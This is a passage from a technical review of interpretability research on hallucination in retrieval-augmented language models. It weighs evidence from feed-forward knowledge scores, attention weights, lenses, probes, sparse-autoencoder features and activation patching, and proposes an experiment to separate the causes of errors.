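To measure the contribution of memory, Sun and colleagues use the Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS). They apply the logit lens to a token's state just before a feed-forward layer and again just after it, and calculate how far the predicted probabilities moved:

$$\text{PKS}^{\,l} = \text{JSD}\left(q(x^{\text{mid},l}) \,\Vert\, q(x^{l})\right)$$

Here $x^{\text{mid},l}$ is the state after the attention heads of layer $l$ have added their output, $x^{l}$ is the state after the feed-forward layer has added its own, and $q$ converts a state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

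$$\text{JSD}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and can't exceed about 0.69. Each layer's score for a response is the average over the response's tokens.

Suppose "Oslo" has a logit of 4 and "Bergen" has a logit of 3, and a feed-forward layer adds 3 to the logit of "Bergen". If these are the only two words, the probability of "Oslo" falls from 73% to 12%, and the layer's PKS is 0.21.

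The score has no sign, so a layer that raised "Oslo" from 12% to 73% would also get 0.21, although it helped the document's answer. The score also depends on how settled the prediction already was. If "Oslo" is already 4 points ahead and a layer adds the same 3 points, the score is only 0.005 because the prediction barely changes. Hallucinated answers could therefore have higher scores partly because the model is less certain when it writes them.

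Feed-forward layers also do more than recall facts. They process whatever is in the state, including content that attention heads have just copied from the document, so a large shift may not necessarily come from memory. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that PKS rises when knowledge is put into a model's weights. The score therefore responds to stored knowledge, but it may respond to other things as well.

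*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a signed measure of how much each feed-forward layer raises or lowers the probability of the token that the model actually writes. In the first example above, the layer would get +0.61 if the model wrote "Bergen" and −0.61 if it wrote "Oslo". The paper also divides the rest of the token's probability among six other sources, including the retrieved context, the question and the words already written. It notes that a large feed-forward contribution is normal for words like "the" and "of" and suspicious mainly for names. PKS averages over all words, so a response's score gives little information about the few that carry its facts.

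### Late layers in hallucinated answers

In Llama-2-7B-chat, Sun and colleagues found that the later feed-forward layers had significantly higher PKS in hallucinated responses than in truthful ones. The average over all layers was also higher. They called the later layers whose scores correlated most strongly with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs", but they did not test whether these layers hold more facts than others. The comparison also pools the three RAGTruth tasks, so the large share of business descriptions among the hallucinated responses could affect both PKS and the External Context Score (ECS).

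Their explanation is that the earlier layers can produce a truthful answer when the context is sufficient, but knowledge added by deeper layers then interferes with that answer. However, the token-level version of their detector worked best on RAGTruth when it used more than a few late layers: 10 of the 32 feed-forward layers in Llama-2-7B, 17 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B and 30 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B.

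PKS is hard to interpret. Some questions Llama-2-7B-chat could answer correctly without documents, as judged by GPT-4o. When the model had documents for these questions, its PKS was lower than in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues take this as support for their view that too much parametric knowledge does harm, but these are the questions for which the model's memory is most useful. The low scores make sense if PKS measures changes in the model's prediction. When the attention heads have already made the right answer the most likely, feed-forward layers that also favour it hardly change the probabilities. A low PKS can therefore mean that memory agrees with the document rather than that it contributes little.

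### Ten times the normal output

Sun and colleagues also multiplied the output of the five feed-forward layers most closely linked to hallucination by ten, and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the words of truthful responses. For comparison, they did the same to the nearest other feed-forward layers. Amplifying the five selected layers reduced that likelihood significantly more.

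This shows that too much output from those layers can harm a truthful answer, but not that their output is excessive when the model hallucinates on its own. Suppose "Bergen" normally loses by 3 points to 4, and one layer supplies 0.5 of its 3 points. Multiplying that layer's output by ten raises its contribution to 5, and "Bergen" wins by 7.5 to 4, even though the layer's normal contribution was harmless. The selected layers may also produce larger vectors than their neighbours, in which case multiplying them by ten would do more damage regardless of what they store. A closer test would start from hallucinated answers and reduce the output of these layers without changing attention.

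### What PKS adds to a detector

If memory is a separate cause, a measure of it should detect errors that ECS misses. Sun and colleagues tested each score alone and both together on RAGTruth and Dolly (AC), a set of summaries, questions and information-extraction tasks with accurate documents. The table gives AUROC for the token-level detector.

| Model | RAGTruth: PKS | RAGTruth: ECS | RAGTruth: both | Dolly: PKS | Dolly: ECS | Dolly: both |
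|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.688 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.670 |

On RAGTruth, ECS is the better single score for every model, and PKS adds only 0.01 to 0.02 to it. On Dolly, PKS adds 0.03 to 0.06 and is slightly better than ECS alone for two of the three models. Neither score is clearly more important.

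The small gain on RAGTruth may mean that the two scores often respond to the same event. If feed-forward layers push the prediction from "Oslo" to "Bergen", PKS rises. ECS falls because the final state now represents "Bergen" and is less similar to the text the heads attended to. A strong memory would then produce both signs that Sun and colleagues treat as separate causes, even if nothing the copying heads retrieved was lost.

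### Late layers again, in financial questions

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, on questions about the financial reports of large US companies. An automatic detector and two language models labelled the answers, which left 1,852 responses and 7,799 labelled spans. PKS was higher for hallucinated text in nearly every layer except the last, and the difference was largest in the later layers. Tan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations arise when these layers inject too much parametric knowledge. They did not find the link between hallucination and copying heads that Sun and colleagues reported for Llama.

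The pattern in the late layers therefore holds for a second model family and a different kind of document. But the study is correlational, and some of the model errors it examines have little to do with memory. In the sample record that Tan and colleagues print, the flagged text is a calculation in which the model divided −2,161 by 10,327 and got −20.7% instead of −20.9%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is unlikely to have memorised a wrong growth rate for one business unit of one company. If PKS was high for that text, it probably reflected bad arithmetic.

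Another result makes a causal reading even harder to support. Tan and colleagues applied the trained detector to answers by GPT-4.1 mini, using the internal states of Qwen3-0.6B as it processed the same text. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.4, about the same as the 74.7 on Qwen's own answers. Qwen's feed-forward layers can't have caused errors in text that another model wrote, so at least in this setting, the scores must reflect something about the text itself, such as how poorly it fits the document.

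### Correct citations with stronger feed-forward updates

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about feed-forward layers. They had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents, with a source number after each sentence, and examined the model's internal state at the digit of each citation. They counted a citation as hallucinated if Llama-3.1-70B judged that the cited document did not support the sentence. It agreed fairly well with human assessors on 100 of these judgments (mean kappa 0.68). The 3-billion-parameter model produced 208 correct and 93 hallucinated citations, and the 8-billion-parameter model produced 465 and 107.

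They calculated four scores. In the formulas, $a_j$ is a head's attention weight on token j, $h_j$ is that token's last-layer state, and $h$ is the last-layer state of the digit. The vectors $v_{\text{attn}}$ and $v_{\text{ffn}}$ are what a layer's attention heads and feed-forward layer add to the residual stream. The last two columns give the direction in which scores for correct citations differ from those for hallucinated ones, across three types of classifier.

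| Score | Formula | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Alignment (CAS): similarity to the attended documents | $\cos\left(\sum_j a_j h_j,\; h\right)$ | Higher | Mixed |
| Beginning-of-Sentence Attention (BAS): attention to the first token of the input | $a_1$ | Higher | Higher |
| Parametric Force (PFS): size of the feed-forward update | $\lVert v_{\text{ffn}} \rVert$ | Higher | Higher |
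| Pathway Alignment (PAS): agreement between the two updates | $\cos\left(v_{\text{attn}},\; v_{\text{ffn}}\right)$ | Higher | Higher with two classifiers, lower with the best one |

Dassen and colleagues conclude that strong feed-forward activity helps a model cite correctly, as long as it is coordinated with attention. In their account, the smaller model cites correctly when its attention and feed-forward layers reinforce each other, and the larger model does so when they contribute different information.

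The PFS result is more solid than the PAS result because it has the same direction in both models with every classifier. The change of sign in PAS appears with only one of the three classifiers. The best detector for the 8B model used only the 25% of components that correlated most strongly with the labels, whereas the 3B detector used all of them. The difference may therefore come from this selection rather than from model size.

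As a detector, FACTUM did much better than ReDeEP's two scores on the 8B model. The gap was widest with logistic regression, where FACTUM's AUROC was 0.737 against 0.536. It was smaller with an explainable boosting machine (0.736 against 0.613) and with logistic regression on the 3B model (0.715 against 0.668). Perplexity, which only measures how low a probability the model gave its own token, reached 0.670 on the 8B model, beating ReDeEP's scores with all three classifiers.

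Dassen and colleagues' explanation for ReDeEP's weak result is partly mistaken. They write that ECS covers the entire prompt, so attention to the instructions, the question and the first token dilutes the signal from the documents. But the formula Sun and colleagues published selects tokens only from the retrieved context. If Dassen and colleagues reimplemented ECS as they describe it, the 0.536 may understate what ReDeEP can do. Their other criticism, that PKS depends on the unreliable logit lens, is fair. CAS improves on ECS by weighting each context token by its attention instead of counting the top 10% equally. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of a vector, so a head that puts 1% of its attention on the documents can still have a high CAS.

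### Source numbers and remembered facts

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because PFS and PKS measure different things. PFS is the length of the vector a feed-forward layer adds, and PKS is the resulting change in the prediction. If a layer adds 3 points to the score of an answer that is already well ahead, its update may be long while its PKS is close to zero. Correct answers could therefore have long updates that reinforce the document's answer, while wrong answers have updates that switch the prediction to another answer.

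The tasks also differ in whether the model could have learned the answer in training. The correct citation number depends on how the documents are numbered in the input, so the model can't have memorized it, and no remembered answer competes with it as "Bergen" competes with "Oslo". Dassen and colleagues give an example in which the model correctly states a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that says 10 mg. They suggest that a high PFS reflects the model checking a claim against its memory, but the layers could equally be matching the finished sentence to a document or producing the citation format.

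FACTUM is therefore good evidence that strong feed-forward activity isn't a sign of error in general. It provides little evidence on whether stored knowledge overrides documents when a model states a fact. Testing that requires giving a model a document that contradicts its stored knowledge.

### When models follow the document

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports such a test on five recent models, with 9,970 calls in total. The 450 questions came from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and most were about films, books and their makers. Each document was a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions by their subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in training data.

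In the first setting, the model was given the false sentence and the question. In the second, it had answered from memory in an earlier turn and was then given the sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. In the third, the instructions named the source to use. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: famous | Told to use own knowledge |
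|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the instructions were to rely only on the document, all five models followed it practically every time, however famous the subject.

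Ordinary RAG resembles the first setting, often with an instruction to use the documents. Under those conditions, four of the five models almost never answered from memory instead of the document, even about famous subjects. This suggests that stored knowledge is not the usual cause of contradictions in strong recent models, at least when the document is short and clear. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, and it departed from the document mostly where its memory was good. In a single-turn version of the second setting, it followed the sentence in 83.0% of cases when its answer from memory was wrong, but in only 56.6% when that answer was right.

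In the second setting, the model's earlier answer was part of the conversation, so attention heads could copy it from there, and the conflict was partly between two pieces of context. Memory must still play some role, because the models defended the famous facts more even though every question had an earlier answer. The low figures for DeepSeek V3 also don't mean that it answered from memory in all other cases, since it gave neither answer 25.5% of the time.

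All the documents were false, so a model that rejected them was usually right. In RAG hallucination, the document is true and the model's memory is outdated or wrong. Some of the false sentences were also absurd, which gives a model reasons to reject them that an accurate document would not. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the answer more than the strength of the memory does. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, though model families differed widely. But replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of remembered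 answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. The stored fact was the same in both cases, but the wording changed how strongly the prompt brought it out.

Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the single false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. All 31 models became more likely to give the document's answer. Retrieved documents are usually coherent passages, so experiments that use a single contradictory sentence probably overestimate how often models in RAG systems answer from memory instead of the document.

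With the logit lens, they found that the remembered and the supplied answer separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits the idea that late feed-forward layers determine which answer the model gives, but it fits equally well if late attention heads do. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which examines conflicts between two remembered answers, found larger contributions from attention than from feed-forward layers, mainly late in the model. A remembered answer can evidently reach the last token through attention heads, and PKS would miss that contribution because it measures only feed-forward layers.

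### Memory that the document switches off

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) suggests that the sum in the shipping example is too simple. The experiments tested vision-language models on texts that contradicted a known fact about a person, building or artwork. Each question identified the subject by name or by picture. The results cover only cases in which the model could recognise the subject and recall the fact. Most models followed the text more often when the question used the name. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the country it remembered instead of the one in the text in 2.2% of cases with the name and 83.0% with the picture. The gap varied widely between models and questions, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost none.

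To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues first disabled feed-forward layers at the position of the subject, five at a time. Disabling early-to-middle layers moved the models towards the document's answer when the subject was shown as a picture, but changed little when it was given by name. When they then blocked attention from the subject's name to the supplied text, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. Restoring the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, with the block still in place, removed most of that shift.

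When these models read a name, attention to the document reduces how much the feed-forward layers that follow recall the old fact. A picture takes more layers to recognise, and by then the feed-forward layers have already retrieved the fact. In the shipping example, the word "Varnholt" in the question would attend to the notice, and the feed-forward layers at that position would then contribute less about Bergen. The model answers "Oslo" partly because "Bergen" gets a lower score than it otherwise would.

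In the RAG results, PKS measures feed-forward activity at the positions of the generated words, but the recall that Paraselli and colleagues found happens earlier in the model, at the position of the subject. A high PKS in late layers may therefore reflect an outcome that earlier layers had already decided. Neglect of the document can also cause the remembered answer to be strong. If the attention heads at "Varnholt" miss the notice, "Oslo" gets less support and nothing suppresses the remembered "Bergen". Someone who looked only at the last token would find a strong remembered answer and blame the feed-forward layers, although attention failed first. This kind of suppression requires the documents to come before the question, as they did in these prompts, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens.

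### Outvoted or erased

Treating a stronger memory as a third cause, separate from missed context and information loss, is more useful than counting it as a kind of loss. "Loss" then covers only cases in which the signal for "Oslo" itself shrinks. Under the broader definition, every contradiction that follows correct attention would be a loss, and the term would no longer explain anything.

The odds between "Oslo" and "Bergen" are the same in both cases, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, and subtracting 2.5 from "Oslo" changes that difference as much as adding 2.5 to "Bergen". The cases can be told apart by comparing "Oslo" with a third word that neither the document nor the memory supports, such as "Madrid". Suppose "Madrid" scores 0 and "Oslo" leads it by 4 in the healthy case. If a later component cancels part of the document's signal, that lead falls to 1.5.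 If the memory is stronger, "Bergen" moves ahead of both, but "Oslo" still leads "Madrid" by 4. The document's answer should therefore remain a strong runner-up when the memory is stronger, but fall towards the unsupported words when its own signal is cancelled.

This distinction is harder to draw in real models, because they rescale the final state before scoring. If a large contribution from memory doubles the length of the state, the rescaling halves every score, and the lead of "Oslo" over "Madrid" drops from 4 to 2 even though no component removed anything. A researcher would have to hold the scale fixed to distinguish this effect from cancellation. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report such a comparison, so it is unknown how many of their errors occurred because the document's answer was outvoted rather than erased.

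## What attention weights and internal readouts can prove

To find out why a model wrote "Bergen" instead of "Oslo", a researcher has to know how much attention the heads gave to "Oslo", what they copied from it, and what later components did to the result. No single tool measures all of this. Some tools only read the model's internal state, and others change it and record how the output responds. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first kind as showing what a model represents and the second as showing what it uses. Much of the evidence on RAG hallucination comes from tools that only read the internal state.

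### Attention weights ignore what a head copies

An attention weight measures the share of a head's attention that a token receives, but not how much information the head takes from that token. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measure token j's contribution by the length of a weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head's value and output matrices extract from the token. They call this norm-based analysis.

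Suppose a head gives "Oslo" 60% of its attention and "freight" 30%. If the vector from "Oslo" has length 1 and the one from "freight" has length 4, their contributions are 0.6 and 1.2, so "freight" contributes twice as much as "Oslo" with half the attention.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, an early model that reads text but does not write it. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Many heads gave large weights to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but its vectors were so short that it contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were about the same. If this holds in language models that write text, raw weights exaggerate the role of punctuation and common words and may understate that of a rare name.

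Vector length is still an incomplete measure, because a long vector from "Oslo" might encode only that the word names a city. To learn whether a head favours "Oslo" in particular, one has to take the dot product of its output and the vector that the final scoring step uses for "Oslo". Weak copying would appear as a high attention weight with a low dot product.

### Averages hide the heads that matter

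Averaging attention over all heads can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose one of 1,024 heads gives "Oslo" 80% of its attention and every other head gives it 1%. The average is 1.08%. If the useful head stops attending to "Oslo", the average falls only to 1.00%.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that patching only 10 attention heads recovered over 95% of the measured effect of the context on the answer. The components that mattered when the model answered from memory were largely different.

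The heads whose attention differs most between right and wrong answers may not cause the errors on their own. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines a model that operates websites and sometimes selects a button that does not exist. Heads in layer 22 differed most between valid and hallucinated selections. But when the researchers added noise to one head at a time, the probability of a valid selection barely changed for most heads. A difference in attention may be spread over many heads that matter only together, or it may be a side effect of the error.

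### Lenses for the middle layers

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if the remaining layers added nothing, but those layers may add much the same thing on every input. Suppose they always add 2 to the score for "Oslo" and subtract 1 from the score for "Bergen". If the lens shows "Bergen" ahead by 3 to 2 at a middle layer, the final scores will still put "Oslo" ahead by 4 to 2.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measures this bias by comparing the lens's average predictions with the model's own. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two models from another family, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often just returned the input token.

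The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned adjustment at each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average. The matrix $A_l$ maps layer $l$'s representation to the final layer's, since the two layers may store the same concept in different directions. Researchers train both to match the model's final predictions on ordinary text, without changing the model, and the resulting readout is much less biased.

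This training can make the tuned lens hide information loss, because the lens learns to predict the model's final output. If states that contain "Oslo" usually lead to "Bergen", the lens may show "Bergen" from the start. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports a similar criticism, that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer when a model works through an unstated intermediate step.

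That criticism comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who propose the Jacobian lens instead. They calculate how a small change in a layer's state would change the final state at the same and later positions, then average over 1,000 varied texts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h_l)\right)$$

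Here t is the position of the change, t′ is the same or a later position, and $W_U$ is the final scoring matrix. The lens shows which words a state tends to make the model write, now or later. Its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that fit in one token. It may also work poorly on small models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium.

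The choice of lens matters less in some recent models. In a small check in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made little difference. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model put its content into words. On reasoning problems, the two agreed at 75.6% of steps in the middle layers. At nearly all the other steps, Patchscopes found the expected answer and the logit lens missed it. A clear "Oslo" in the logit lens is therefore better evidence than its absence. Some of the 218 cases in which Ma and colleagues never saw the correct token rank first may be misses of this kind.

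A lens can also miss an answer that appears in an unexpected form. In the website study, the lens often showed the Chinese word for "search" at layer 24, before the model settled on the English one, so tracking only the English word would have placed the choice at too late a layer.

### Probes and the task they recognise

A classifier trained on a model's hidden states, called a probe, can extract information that the model never uses. Probes trained to detect hallucination can also succeed by picking up something that only correlates with hallucination.

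Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that a simple probe on Llama-2-7B-chat's last layer perfectly identified the business-description prompts in RAGTruth (AUROC 1.0). These prompts contain JSON data, and most of the descriptions the model writes from them contain hallucinations, so a detector could do well just by recognizing the task.

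To see how well, the researchers built a rule that labels every business description as hallucinated and everything else as truthful. It reached an AUROC of 0.712 on Llama-2-7B's responses, against 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP. Its correlation with the human labels was higher than that of either version. They then ran ReDeEP's token-level version on each task separately:

| Model | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks |
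|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.597 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

For every model, the pooled figure is higher than the figure for any single task. On Llama-2-7B's business descriptions, the score tended to rank truthful responses as more suspicious than untruthful ones. For question answering, a weak signal remains. The mix of tasks therefore explains much of the accuracy that seemed to support Sun and colleagues' account of the mechanism.

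Detectors performed worse on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues tuned or trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. ReDeEP scored 0.516, logistic regression on the model's hidden states 0.514, and a classifier using sparse-autoencoder features 0.485. SAPLMA, an older detector trained on hidden states, scored highest at 0.552, little better than guessing. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly fell from 0.622 to 0.501 when the researchers used settings chosen for RAGTruth.

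Part of the drop on SQuAD may come from how the answers were labeled. Human annotators compared RAGTruth responses with the supplied text, whereas Llama-3-70B compared SQuAD answers with reference answers. Even so, if these scores measured a general failure to use documents, they should work at least moderately well on another set of questions about short passages. Detection accuracy is therefore not evidence of such a failure, though the results don't rule one out.

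Good transfer would not establish a cause either. Like Tan and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues found that one model's internal states can flag errors in another's text. Llama-2-7B's states flagged errors in Llama-3-8B's responses about as well as Llama-3-8B's own states did, or better.

### Features that respond to unsupported details

In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) built RAGLens, a detector that does better within single tasks. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable concept. RAGLens records each feature's highest value in a response, selects the 1,000 features most informative about hallucination, and adds up a learned contribution from each.

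With Llama-2-7B, RAGLens scored 0.841 on RAGTruth. In a separate comparison, it scored 0.884 on questions, 0.845 on business descriptions and 0.819 on summaries, so its performance doesn't depend only on the mix of tasks. Transfer between tasks was uneven. A detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on questions, but one trained on business descriptions scored only 0.539 on summaries.

Its features are more useful here than its accuracy because the researchers could change them. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B becomes active just before the model invents a number or date, for example at "of" in "at the age of" when the context gives no age. If the feature caused the invention, suppressing it should help prevent it. But the model still invented an age (25 and 30) with the feature set to 0 or −20, and wrote "an unspecified age" with it set to 20. In an example about a release date, setting the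 feature to 0 produced the harmless "in the future", while −20 produced an invented year.

In these examples, a high value of the feature predicts an error, but raising it further prevents one, whereas the detector score alone would have suggested lowering it. There are only a few examples, but they suggest that the feature is more a sign of errors than a cause of them.

Xiong and colleagues also edited the documents to see what another feature responds to. A model had put soft-ball candy at 245 to 250 degrees Fahrenheit, the passage's figure for firm-ball candy, and the feature was active on the wrong numbers. The feature's activity fell when the researchers changed the passage to agree with the response, and also when they removed the passage, so it seems to respond to a conflict with the context and not just to a false number.

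This shows that the model's state contained information about the conflict while it processed the wrong numbers. The model may still have neglected the passage when it generated them, because attention heads can compare a number with the passage after the model has written it. Only a feature that is active before the wrong word could show what information was available when the model generated that word. The age feature is active early enough, but it concerns unsupported additions, where the document contains no correct answer that the model could have lost.

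### LUMINA and the question of what a score measures

Yeh and colleagues designed LUMINA to measure use of the context more directly than ReDeEP does. Its context score compares the model's next-token probabilities with the retrieved documents (P) and with random ones (Q). With the similarity measure they chose, their formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \sum_v \left(P(v) - Q(v)\right) \hat{e}_v \right\rVert^2$$

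where $\hat{e}_v$ is the embedding of token v, the vector that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1. Suppose "Oslo" has a probability of 73% with the real notice and 5% with a random document, and "Bergen" has the rest. If their embeddings are at right angles, the score is 0.46. If the embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, it is only 0.09. A document can therefore change the answer completely and still get a low score if the two answers are similar words.

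The score for internal knowledge measures how late the model settles on its most probable token:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\left(1 - \min(q_l / p,\; 1)\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l / H_l}$$

Here p is the token's final probability, $q_l$ is its probability in the logit lens at layer l, and $H_l$ is the entropy (uncertainty) of the lens's prediction there. The score rises when the token's probability in late layers is still far below its final value. The reasoning is that late changes reflect knowledge added inside the model. But an attention head can also copy "Oslo" from the document in a late layer, and the score would count that as internal knowledge.

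To validate the two scores, Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions:

| Score | Prediction | Test statistic (t) in four models |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Higher with documents than without | 73 to 94 |
| Context | Higher for summaries than for questions | 6 to 28 |
| Internal | Higher without documents than with | 91 to 109 |
| Internal | Higher for business descriptions than for summaries | 8 to 16 |

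All four held in every model. The statistics are large partly because the sample has more than 65,000 tokens, many of them from the same responses.

A valid measure must pass these tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a measure is valid. Without documents, a model is probably less certain, so its prediction may settle later whether or not it draws on memory. A score that measures general difficulty could pass the third test, and perhaps the fourth. The first test is more convincing because the context score involves changing the documents, which makes it a causal measure of whether they affect the next word.

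As a detector, LUMINA scored between 0.915 and 0.990 on HalluRAG, where the mix of tasks can't explain the result. On RAGTruth, with the tasks pooled, it scored between 0.745 and 0.857, and ReDeEP did slightly better than LUMINA with Llama-3-8B.

### What activation patching adds

Activation patching copies part of the model's state from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the city where the Colosseum stands. When they replaced one state in that run with the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the inserted state. A state can therefore lead the model to an answer other than the one the logit lens ranks first.

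Patching is the best of these tools for showing cause, but the patched run may combine states that never occur together. Suppose a researcher inserts a copying head's output from a run with the Oslo notice into a run without it. A copy-suppressing head, like the one McDougall and colleagues studied, works by attending to an earlier "Oslo" in the text. The patched run has no earlier "Oslo", so the suppression fails and the copying head's output appears to have more effect than it would in normal use.

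Removing a component by setting its output to zero can similarly put the model in an unusual state, because later layers may depend on what the component normally adds. It is safer to replace the output with the component's average output, or with its output on a closely matched prompt.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that would help in RAG experiments. One takes the inserted state from a prompt with the same structure but different words, to check that the effect depends on the particular content. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads. Patching also needs a run in which the model succeeds, so *Failure by Interference* (2025) had to leave out tasks that a model never got right.

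### A test that could separate the causes

No study has yet distinguished between neglect, weak copying, cancellation and a stronger memory on the same hallucinated word in RAG. The design proposed below aims to do this.

Researchers would select contradictions where the document gives one clear answer, and stop the model just before it writes the wrong word. They would also collect similar questions that the model answers correctly, to learn how much attention its copying heads normally give the right word and how strongly they raise its score. They would then make one change at a time, each from the original state, and record the scores of "Oslo", "Bergen" and an unsupported word such as "Madrid".

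One change raises attention to "Oslo", but no higher than its normal level. Another leaves attention unchanged and restores the heads' output to its normal strength. The researchers then remove later heads and feed-forward layers one at a time. The table shows the effects of these changes on the four failures in the shipping example, listing the score for "Oslo" before the score for "Bergen". "Madrid" scores 0 throughout.

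| Cause | No change | Normal attention | Normal copying | Suppressing head removed | Feed-forward layer worth 3 points to "Bergen" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0.5–3 | **4–3** | 0.5–3 | 0.5–3 | **0.5–0** |
| Weak copying | 1.6–3 | 1.6–3 | **4–3** | 1.6–3 | **1.6–0** |
| Cancellation | 1.5–3 | 1.5–3 | 1.5–3 | **4–3** | **1.5–0** |
| Stronger memory | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | **4–3** |

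Bold entries mark the cases where the model answers "Oslo". If normal attention corrects the answer, the cause is neglect. If normal copying corrects it while attention stays the same, the heads attended to the right word but passed on too little. If removing a later component raises "Oslo" relative to "Madrid", that component was cancelling the document's signal, which is information loss in the strict sense.

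Removing the feed-forward layer corrects the answer in every row, so that correction can't show that a stronger memory caused the error. Better evidence of a stronger memory is that, with the final rescaling held fixed, "Oslo" already leads "Madrid" by the normal margin and restoring attention or copying changes nothing.

The strength of each change matters just as much. If "Oslo" scores 4 and "Bergen" scores 4.5, forcing all of the head's attention onto "Oslo" raises its score to 5 and corrects the answer, even though the head's attention was normal before the change. Doubling the head's output would correct three of the four failures in the table. As a control, researchers should force the same amount of attention onto an unrelated passage.

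Real errors may also have several causes, or several components that each lower the score of "Oslo" a little. Removing one of them might raise that score without changing the answer, so the scores are more informative than the final word. The attention change would also have to cover the question's tokens, because a fact can reach the answer indirectly through them. Otherwise, the test could miss neglect that happened earlier.

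### Parts of the test in existing work

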